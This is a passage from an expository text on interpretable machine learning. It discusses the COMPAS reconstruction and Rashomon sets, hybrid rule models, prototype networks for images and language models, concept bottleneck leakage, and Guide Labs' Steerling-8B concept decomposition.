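Rudin and colleagues criticize ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age. That detail of their criticism seems to be wrong, because ProPublica's table shows three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. But the bands are coarse, and Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger, so an age difference within a band could still show up as an effect of race.

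ProPublica reached its other main finding without a surrogate, by counting errors directly from the scores and court records. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the finding on the basis that it is a direct count. Rudin and colleagues reply that the comparison doesn't account for differences in age and criminal history, and that a model based on age alone would be just as "unfair" by this measure. The CORELS lists don't use race, and they also wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones. So the unequal error rates are real, but they don't prove that COMPAS uses race.

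Northpointe responded to the reconstruction by saying that the formula in its guide is an informal description that omits how COMPAS transforms the variables. In their 2020 rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues point out that the guide presents the formula as an equation, and they take Northpointe's response as a sign that age does enter non-linearly. They also report Northpointe's claim that COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If so, COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, and Rudin accepts that it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. Publishing a deep network's weights would not make the network interpretable.

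Transparency also doesn't reveal every kind of bias. In her commentary *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova argues that bias from unrepresentative data may be as hard to detect in a simple model as in a black box. Rudin and colleagues think an interpretable model would often make such bias much easier to detect.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

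Rudin's argument would matter little if COMPAS were an isolated case. The reason to expect more cases like it is the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for situations in which many different models are about equally accurate. (In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.) The Rashomon set contains every model *f* whose loss is close to that of the best model, *f*\*:

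L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + ε

The analyst chooses ε, the loss of performance that still counts as negligible.

The Broward data show how a large set can arise. Each of the ten test groups has about 690 people. If a model's true accuracy is 66.5%, chance alone makes its measured accuracy vary between groups of that size by about √(0.665 × 0.335 / 690), or 1.8 percentage points. Angelino and colleagues found the same spread. Two models that differ by one point are hard to tell apart on such data, so many models count as equally good.

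*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why a large Rashomon set is likely to include a simple model. Suppose the set contains a complicated model and every model whose predictions are within some distance δ of it. If simple models can approximate any complicated one to within δ, the set contains at least one simple model. For example, suppose the best model is a risk curve that falls smoothly with age, and replacing the curve with three flat steps changes the prediction for 1% of people. Accuracy drops by at most one percentage point, so with ε set at one point, the stepped model is also in the set.

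*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves results of this kind under stated assumptions, and Rudin says only that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models. A "simple" model here is one from a smaller class of functions, such as lower-degree polynomials, and it can still be hard to read. Finding the simple model can also be a very hard computing problem, and the argument doesn't include a method for doing so.

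*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb: run several very different algorithms on the data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it's worth searching for a simple model. Rudin would make whoever sells the black box responsible for this search. One proposed law would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

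### Images and text

Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a major advantage in accuracy on images. Very different algorithms therefore don't perform alike there, so the rule of thumb counts against short rule lists. A short list of rules about pixels would also make no sense, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that vision networks have Rashomon sets. It cites more interpretable networks, such as ones that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, that turned out to be as accurate as the originals. These results show that different networks can be equally accurate, but the alternatives are still deep networks, and only some of their steps are readable. On tabular data, researchers have found accurate models that fit on an index card, while on images they have so far produced deep networks with a more readable final stage.

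The evidence on text is thinner. The power-grid project drew on free-text repair tickets, and its most accurate models were sparse. But people had first turned the records into meaningful features, and the task was to predict grid failures, which is much easier than producing language. The argument from scarce data also weakens as datasets grow. With a million test cases instead of 690, chance would move the measured accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points, and a model that was one point worse would be easy to spot. An analyst could still decide that one point doesn't matter, but would be knowingly accepting lower accuracy. Steerling-8B, a language model whose developers measured how much performance it lost by being transparent, provides more direct evidence.

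### Surrogates as toy models

If no readable model is accurate enough, a surrogate may be the only simple description available. The best defence of using one is that a false model can still explain something, as some scientific models do. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract each other. Neither is true, yet the law explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Leaving out the molecules' size and attraction makes the cause easier to see. Similarly, a surrogate could show that a bank's network mostly responds to debt, even if the surrogate mispredicts the network's decisions for some applicants.

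Rudin, Wang and Coker's own work on COMPAS supports this defence. Their age curve approximates the score from the outside and leaves out most of it, but it showed that the formula in the guide was probably wrong, and Northpointe's reply suggests they were right.

Anyone who makes this defence concedes Rudin's second step, that the surrogate is wrong somewhere. The defence also works only for people who know what the model leaves out. Physicists can rely on the gas law because they have compared it with real gases and know that it fails at high pressure. An analyst would likewise have to test a surrogate against the network, including on cases where features that are usually correlated are not. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations, and a defender of toy models could accept that.

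Toy models are also little help to someone contesting a single decision. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake, but he couldn't show that it had affected his score without the formula. A summary of how COMPAS usually behaves would not have settled whether it had.

### Rules first, black box second

A hybrid model uses readable rules for some cases and a black box for the rest. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) introduced one called Hybrid Rule Sets, which has one set of rules for positive decisions and another for negative ones. A case that meets no rule in either set goes to the black box, which can be any already trained model. The rules determine the decisions in the cases they cover, so there is no second model for them to describe wrongly.

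The transparency of a hybrid is the share of cases that the readable part decides. A black box alone has a transparency of 0, and an interpretable model alone has a transparency of 1. To choose the rules, the training algorithm balances three quantities, which in simplified form means minimising

error + θ₁ × complexity of the rules − θ₂ × transparency

A larger θ₂ makes the rules cover more cases. If θ₁ is very large, the penalty for adding any rule outweighs its benefit, and only the black box is left. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) extends the method to allow linear models as the readable part.

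The loss in accuracy depends only on the cases that the rules take over. It equals the transparency multiplied by the gap between the black box's accuracy and the rules' accuracy on those cases. In an invented example, a bank's black box is right for 85% of applicants.

| Transparency | Black box's accuracy on the covered cases | Rules' accuracy on the covered cases | Accuracy of the whole hybrid |
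|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 85.0% |
| 40% | 96% | 96% | 85.0% |
| 70% | 92% | 90% | 83.6% |
| 100% | 85% | 80% | 80.0% |

Transparency can reach 40% with no loss of accuracy, because the first applicants covered are easy to classify and the rules do as well on them as the black box. After that, accuracy falls, and it falls faster as the rules cover more applicants. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses curves like this to compare hybrids, measuring the accuracy-transparency trade-off on each dataset instead of assuming that it always or never exists. It also describes a "sweet spot" at which a hybrid may be more accurate than the black box alone, which can happen if the black box has fitted noise in cases where a simple rule would do better.

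On the Broward data, the rule lists alone did as well as COMPAS alone. Full transparency therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, and COMPAS had no accuracy advantage for a hybrid to preserve. Hybrids make more sense where the black box is more accurate on part of the data.

Average accuracy may not show who gets an explanation. In the bank example, at 70% transparency, the other 30% of applicants learn only that no rule applied to them. They are also the hardest to classify, and the black box is wrong about 31% of them, compared with 10% for the rules on the applicants they cover. A related design, the companion model, lets the user choose between a rule's answer and the black box's for each case. In the hard cases, though, the rule's readable answer is often wrong, and the black box's is somewhat better but comes without reasons.

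## Image classifiers that compare an image with learned prototypes

Short rule lists don't suit images, so Chen, Li and colleagues kept a deep network and made its final stage readable in *This Looks Like That* (2018). Their prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with patches of training photographs, such as the head of one particular woodpecker, and adding up the similarities for each species. These comparisons produce the prediction, unlike the cases that a twin-system retrieves.

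### From photograph to species

ProtoPNet starts with an image encoder, an ordinary image network without its last layer. The encoder turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe roughly one region of the photograph.

The prototype layer stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species. A prototype is a list of the same length as a cell's, so the layer can calculate the distance *d* between the two. For each prototype, it finds the closest of the 49 cells and converts the distance into a similarity score:

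similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, and the score falls towards zero as the distance grows. The final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

In this invented example, the network has only three prototypes, two for a woodpecker and one for a flicker.

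| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest cell | Similarity | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker's head | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Woodpecker's wing | 0.15 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flicker's head | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0 | 1 |

The woodpecker scores 4.6 + 2.0 = 6.6 and the flicker scores 3.0. The network converts these scores into a 97% probability of a woodpecker. Without the wing's contribution, the probability would be 83%.

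Training has three stages:

1. The training program adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong answers, and it also favours photographs with a cell close to a prototype of their own species and no cell close to another species' prototype.
2. It replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. After this projection, every prototype is the encoder's description of a real patch, which the user can see.
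3. It readjusts the final weights and pushes those between a prototype and other species towards zero. This discourages arguments by elimination, such as "it must be a flicker because it lacks a woodpecker's head".

Projection changes the prototypes, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction does not change if the prototypes move only a little and the leading species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of at least 14 points.

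*This looks like what?*, a 2025 survey, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on the encoder, which is as opaque as any other deep network.

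### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNets from six standard image networks and compared each with the ordinary version of the same network. They used photographs cropped to the bird.

| Base network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
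| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototype layer improved the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The best model with the layer was 2.1 points less accurate than the best model without it. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but left 30 prototypes per species for a reader to check. Cropping the photographs also helped, since three individual ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7% on full photographs.

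### Breast lesions

A radiologist deciding on a biopsy needs an explanation more than a birdwatcher does. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms (breast X-rays). They collected 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients at Duke University's health system and used the 516 in which the edge of the mass was circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (spiky, a typical sign of cancer). Most of the excluded masses had obscured edges, which usually call for further imaging.

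An unmodified ProtoPNet was accurate on validation images but relied on regions with no medical relevance. To correct this, four radiologists drew boxes around the masses, one labelled the edge types, and one traced the relevant part of the edge on just 30 images. Training then penalised prototypes for matching anything outside the traced edge or, on images without a traced edge, outside the mass.

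IAIA-BL uses 11 prototypes to score three edge types, then estimates the risk of cancer from those scores alone. Each point for a circumscribed edge subtracts 16 from the total, each point for an indistinct edge subtracts 10, and each point for a spiculated edge adds 6.

The first two rows of the table give the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two rows show how much of the area that most strongly activated the prototypes was in the right place. VGG-16 has no prototypes, so Barnett and colleagues used two post-hoc heat-map methods to estimate which areas influenced its predictions.

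| | IAIA-BL | Original ProtoPNet | VGG-16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge type, 78 test images | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 | – |
| Cancer, 75 test images | 0.84 | – | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% and 53% | – |
| On the traced edge | 41% | 24% | 21% and 24% | – |

IAIA-BL matched the black box on edge types. It scored lower on cancer, but the test had so few cases that the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's cancer score runs from 0.74 to 0.94. It is therefore unclear whether the readable steps reduced accuracy. The radiologists had more information than the models but worked on consumer-grade monitors.

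IAIA-BL does better on location partly because its training penalised the same thing that the measure counts. Even so, 59% of the strongest activation fell outside the traced edge. Barnett and colleagues report that IAIA-BL agreed with their radiologist about edge types more closely than radiologists had agreed with each other in earlier studies. But IAIA-BL had learned from that radiologist's labels, so the comparison favours it. Barnett and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the explanations make radiologists more accurate.

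### Patches that look alike only to the network

A prototype can match the right part of an image for a reason that no radiologist would recognise. ProtoPNet compares patches using the lists of numbers that the encoder produces for them, and two patches with similar lists can look different to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in two experiments with bird images.

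In one test, Hoffmann and colleagues altered photographs so that a prototype would match an arbitrary part of the picture. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach, although the network still named the right species. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, and counted a success if they could move the match for any of the five best-matching prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one base network and 93% with another.

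Such noise doesn't occur by accident, but image compression is common. In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, so compression became a clue to the species. Three ProtoPNets classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when photographs of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. Removing the compression also sharply reduced the similarity between birds and their best-matching prototypes. A user who saw one bird's head beside another would assume that the plumage matched, when much of the similarity came from compression marks.

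The explanation still correctly shows which patches the network compared and how much each comparison counted, but it doesn't show why the encoder gave those patches similar numbers. In medical imaging, where each type of machine can leave different marks on its images, this omission could hide a serious error.

### Can people spot the mistakes?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of 50 people each to test whether four kinds of visual explanation help people judge a classifier's answers. In the ProtoPNet studies, participants saw patches of a bird photograph beside the matching prototypes. They didn't see the species names, so they had to rely on the matches.

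Participants accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. They did no better than guessing on the wrong ones, although people using the other three methods accepted an even larger share of wrong predictions. Another group saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the right one. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, while people who used GradCAM, a post-hoc method that produces heat maps, succeeded 71.2% of the time. GradCAM users' accuracy fell to 26.4% on photographs that the network had misclassified.

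Kim and colleagues attribute the participants' acceptance of wrong answers to confirmation bias. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the studies can't show that prototypes made people more trusting. The participants were online workers rather than bird experts, and the display they saw left out most of the technical detail.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship, but their p-values imply only about ten data points, which is too few to rule out a link.

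Participants said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Both figures exceed any accuracy loss in the bird table, so by that standard they would choose ProtoPNet, even though its explanations had not helped them recognise its errors.

### Repairs and recent designs

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two repairs. On one network, training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rate of their first attack from 99.5% to 34%, but it also cut accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. To fix the compression problem, they compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76% to 78%, close to that of networks trained normally, and the similarity scores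 became steadier. However, this second repair only works for a flaw that the developers already know about.

Other repairs change what the user sees. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate explanation of each prototype, which is a post-hoc method in a design meant to avoid them. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses image segmentation to confine a prototype's picture to one part of the object, such as the head. This makes it clearer where the match is, but users still wouldn't notice if the prototype were responding to compression marks on the head. Some of the measures in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) have the same limitation. They check how well prototypes line up with labelled parts of an object, so a prototype that always lands on the head can score well whatever it responds to there.

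*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes two later designs. ProtoPShare lets several classes share a prototype, and Deformable ProtoPNet lets the parts of a prototype shift position to fit the image.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) reported almost no loss of accuracy on a much larger task. It uses DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, without changing it. DisParQ assigns each small area of a picture to one of 1,024 prototypes, using at most 16 prototypes per picture. It separately records how each part looks, such as which type of wheel a car has. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a classifier that used only this description was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2's own output. On four collections of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, its accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of DINOv2's.

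DisParQ gives up some of ProtoPNet's readability in return. A small transformer combines the prototypes before classification, so a reader can't add up similarities as in the woodpecker example. Like ProtoPNet, DisParQ measures similarity in the encoder's feature space, so the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues found could occur here too.

### Prototypes in a language model

A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or parts of words) at every step. Giving every prototype a separate weight for every token would be too expensive. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, found a cheaper arrangement, which they call PRISM. An ordinary language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, *z*, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for each token. PRISM compares *z* with thousands of prototypes, keeps the most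 similar ones and splits the scores into parts:

W*z* = *a*₁W*p*₁ + *a*₂W*p*₂ + … + W*r*

Each *p* is an active prototype, and each *a* is that prototype's similarity to *z*. The residual, *r*, is the part of *z* that the prototypes don't account for. Each W*p* is a fixed set of preferences among tokens. In a children's story where something broken "can be fixed with a little", one active prototype favours "bit", another favours "help" and "work", and a third favours "love" and "care".

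The equation would hold for any prototypes, because the residual makes up the difference. Training makes the prototypes informative by penalising a large residual and pulling each prototype towards real passages in the training text. Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM doesn't replace its prototypes with training examples, because each passage has only one next token, whereas a prototype should represent a range of them. Users see the nearest passages instead. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) accept designs with a residual channel as intrinsically interpretable in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, but note that their explanations match the computation somewhat less closely.

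Ley and colleagues measured this sacrifice on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Removing the prototypes raised the model's prediction loss from 1.25 to 9.33, while removing the residual raised it to 1.89. The predictions therefore depended mostly on the prototypes, but removing the residual still raised the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens its prediction is spread across) from 3.5 to 6.6. Using 64 prototypes per token instead of 16 made the residual less important, but gave readers four times as many prototypes to check.

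They also trained larger models on 10 billion tokens of web text, alongside ordinary models of the same size. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

| Training text | Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
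| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

PRISM had the higher (worse) perplexity in every pair. It matched the ordinary model's accuracy once, in a later run with more prototypes and fewer of them active at a time. On Nemotron-CC, it caught up in accuracy only after 50 billion tokens, five times as many as the ordinary model had used.

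Because the prototypes' contributions are added together, developers can remove one prototype's influence without retraining. Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 of 16,384 prototypes, chosen because their preferred tokens matched a list of sexual keywords. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, an AI judge's average rating for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 2, with almost no change in text quality. This confirms that the prototypes affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that people understand them, since suppressing a preference for sexual words should make those words rarer whether or not anyone understands the prototypes.

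The prototypes also speed up the search for training passages that influenced an output. On the small story model, once the prototypes active in each passage had been recorded, a search was 470 times faster than with EK-FAC, an established method. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially. Removing the top-ranked passages and retraining the model would test the rankings more directly, and Ley and colleagues call for more studies of this kind.

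PRISM's prototypes explain only the last step, from *z* to the next token. The many layers that compute *z* remain opaque, and Ley and colleagues suggest putting prototypes inside those layers too.

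## Concept bottlenecks and the language model Steerling-8B

A prototype shows people an example but not which of its properties matter. A concept bottleneck model uses named properties instead. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that first predict properties that people have chosen, such as "bone spurs" or "wing colour", and then predict the answer from those properties alone.

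### From concepts to an answer

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction as *f*(*g*(*x*)). The first stage, *g*, turns an input *x* into one score per concept, and the second stage, *f*, turns those scores into an answer. To convert an ordinary network, a developer resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept and penalises wrong concept predictions during training. Training requires examples labelled with their concepts, but the finished network needs no such labels.

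Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts leading to a grade for the severity of arthritis, and 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 attributes leading to one of 200 species. They compared three ways of training:

- Independent training teaches *g* to predict the concepts, and separately teaches *f* to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches *g* first, then trains *f* on *g*'s predictions.
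- Joint training teaches both stages at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to grade arthritis. It increased error on bird photos by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But when Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds and changed which background went with which species between training and testing, the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50% of birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

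The design also lets people correct the network's concepts before it makes its final prediction. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that concept to "absent", and *f* recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird task needed more corrections, and both results assume an expert who makes no mistakes.

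Corrections don't always help. In one jointly trained model with a small λ, they made the predicted knee grades slightly less accurate. The model's scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so replacing them with the true values gave *f* the wrong input.

### What else a concept score can carry

Concept scores are usually probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so neither concept was ever present. The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

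A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. Suppose the 9 gets a score of 0.03 for "is a 4" and the 0 gets 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but the second network can use the difference to tell the digits apart. This is leakage, in which a concept score carries information that the concept itself doesn't contain. Training the stages one after the other didn't prevent it, even though the first network was trained without the odd-or-even task.

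*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the answer from leakage about other concepts. Another of Mahinpei's experiments produced both kinds. The task had three independent yes-or-no facts, and the answer was yes if at least two were true. Knowing only two of the facts limits the AUROC to 0.875, because the missing fact decides the answer whenever the other two differ. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts reached 0.999, so its two scores must have contained information about the missing fact. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing fact didn't solve the problem. The slot didn't reliably pick up that fact, and sometimes held information about the named ones.

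Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model raises its score for "male" by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A user would read the explanation as a link between being young and being male.

Concept whitening is a variant designed to keep concepts separate without a strict bottleneck. It replaces one of a network's normalisation layers with a layer that removes the correlations between activations and rotates them so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) reports about the same accuracy as the original networks. But Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict any of three concepts from any of the axes. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend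 on each other. If *x* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correlation between *x* and *x*² is zero, even though *x* determines *x*².

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences that the odd-or-even network used. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats leakage as impossible in models that do this and train their two stages independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. Many such answers together can come close to identifying a picture, even though each one reveals little about it.

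Leakage persists in some recent designs. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a popular type of bottleneck that needs no hand-labelled concepts leaked strongly.

Some leakage may be worth accepting. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal features leaves out "scales", a strict bottleneck will be bad at recognising reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign if it fills such gaps while the model still responds properly to corrections. A strict bottleneck with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either. Incomplete lists are normal for language models, since nobody can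 list every idea that might affect the next word.

### A library of 33,732 labels

In February 2026, Guide Labs' release post *Steerling-8B* introduced a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company calls the first inherently interpretable one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built it. Like Koh's networks, the model learns from examples labelled with concepts. No suitable library of concepts existed, so Guide Labs had to make one.

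1. A program split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model wrote tags for each passage. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. A language model scored how coherent the groups were, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000.
3. The language model named the remaining groups and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all describe content, and the rest cover things like tone.
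4. A smaller network learned to assign the labels and applied them to about 11 billion passages of training text.

The labels in the training text are noisy. An AI judge rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well labels fitted their passages. The smaller network's labels averaged 2.94 on passages it hadn't trained on, compared with 3.50 for labels that came directly from the tags.

Guide Labs also checked whether the names made sense to people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, but did not see the label. They judged that 55% of the lists they rated formed a recognisable concept, 27% were borderline and 17% incoherent. Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted such lists, without knowing where the names came from.

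| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' label | 3.98 |
| Names written by other annotators | 3.50 |
| Label of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Label of a neighbouring concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |

So the AI-written labels were at least as good as the human ones. But this part of the study covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. It also compared names with words in a text collection, so it didn't test whether anything inside Steerling-8B responds to the concepts.

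### Splitting one output score

Like PRISM, Steerling-8B splits up the list of numbers from which a language model's last layer calculates its token scores. Its concept module divides this list, *h*, into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

- *k* is the known part. Each labelled concept has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as *h*. The module estimates how active each concept is, from 0 to 1, multiplies the direction by that activation, and adds up the results.
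- *u* is the unknown part. The module calculates it in the same way from about 101,000 concepts that have no labels and that the model develops during training.
- ε is the residual, which is whatever remains after subtracting *k* and *u* from *h*.

The last layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits in the same way. A concept's contribution is its activation times its alignment. Alignment is the amount the concept would add to the token's score if it were fully active. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time. This invented example has two of each and shows the score for the token "ballot".

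| Part | Concept | Activation | Alignment with "ballot" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | State elections | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Known | Formal tone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unknown | No. 5,211 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Unknown | No. 88,040 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Residual | – | – | – | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | | **5.5** |

If a user lowers the activation of "state elections" from 0.9 to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the score for "ballot" falls by 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2, to 2.3. The user can calculate this exactly from the table, without running the model again. To find out why the model chose "ballot" over "vote", the user has to split both scores by concept. If "state elections" adds 3.9 to the score for "vote", it favours "vote", because it adds only 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 to the score for "ballot".

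As with PRISM's prototypes, the sum is exact regardless of what the concepts mean. If the module assigned its labels at random, *k* would change, ε would change by the opposite amount, and the score would still be 5.5. How useful the split is therefore depends on how small the residual is and whether the labels are right.

### Masking as a trained form of absence

Steerling-8B also estimates how much each input word mattered. LIME does this by deleting words, which can give a model text unlike its training data. Steerling-8B avoids this problem because it is a diffusion language model, trained on a huge number of texts to fill in random tokens that were replaced with a special mask token. It has therefore learned to treat a mask as missing information.

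Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effects of many small steps from the mask's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) to the word's. The model was trained on both embeddings, but not on the blends between them. Simply swapping the word for a mask and comparing the scores would avoid the blends.

The model can also retrieve training passages similar to its output. Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity, not influence, so removing a retrieved passage from the training data might have made no difference to the output. They define this similarity as measured by the model's own encoder, but in practice a different model produced the stored passages' embeddings, and a small network maps Steerling-8B's activations to match them.

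### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model as one whose training gives its explanations five properties.

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it, to within a stated tolerance.
3. Validity: the changes are of a kind that the model met in training.
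4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. Leakage shows why both kinds are needed. If a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the model can fully satisfy the first three conditions even though the label is incomplete.

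The definition is more precise than most uses of "interpretable", and each condition can be tested separately. But it sets no minimum for coverage, so a model whose explanations covered a tenth of each prediction could qualify if its developers chose that threshold. It also doesn't require the whole model to be readable. Madsen and colleagues describe it as a guarantee for particular questions rather than a claim about every neuron.

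The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The other layers, which compute *h*, are as opaque as in any language model. A user can see that the concept "state elections" raised the score for "ballot", but not why that concept was active.

### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs measures coverage by concept contribution. This is the sum of the absolute values of the known and unknown contributions to a score, divided by the same sum with the residual included. In the "ballot" example, it is (3.8 + 1.1) / (3.8 + 1.1 + 0.6) = 0.89. Steerling-8B's average is 0.876.

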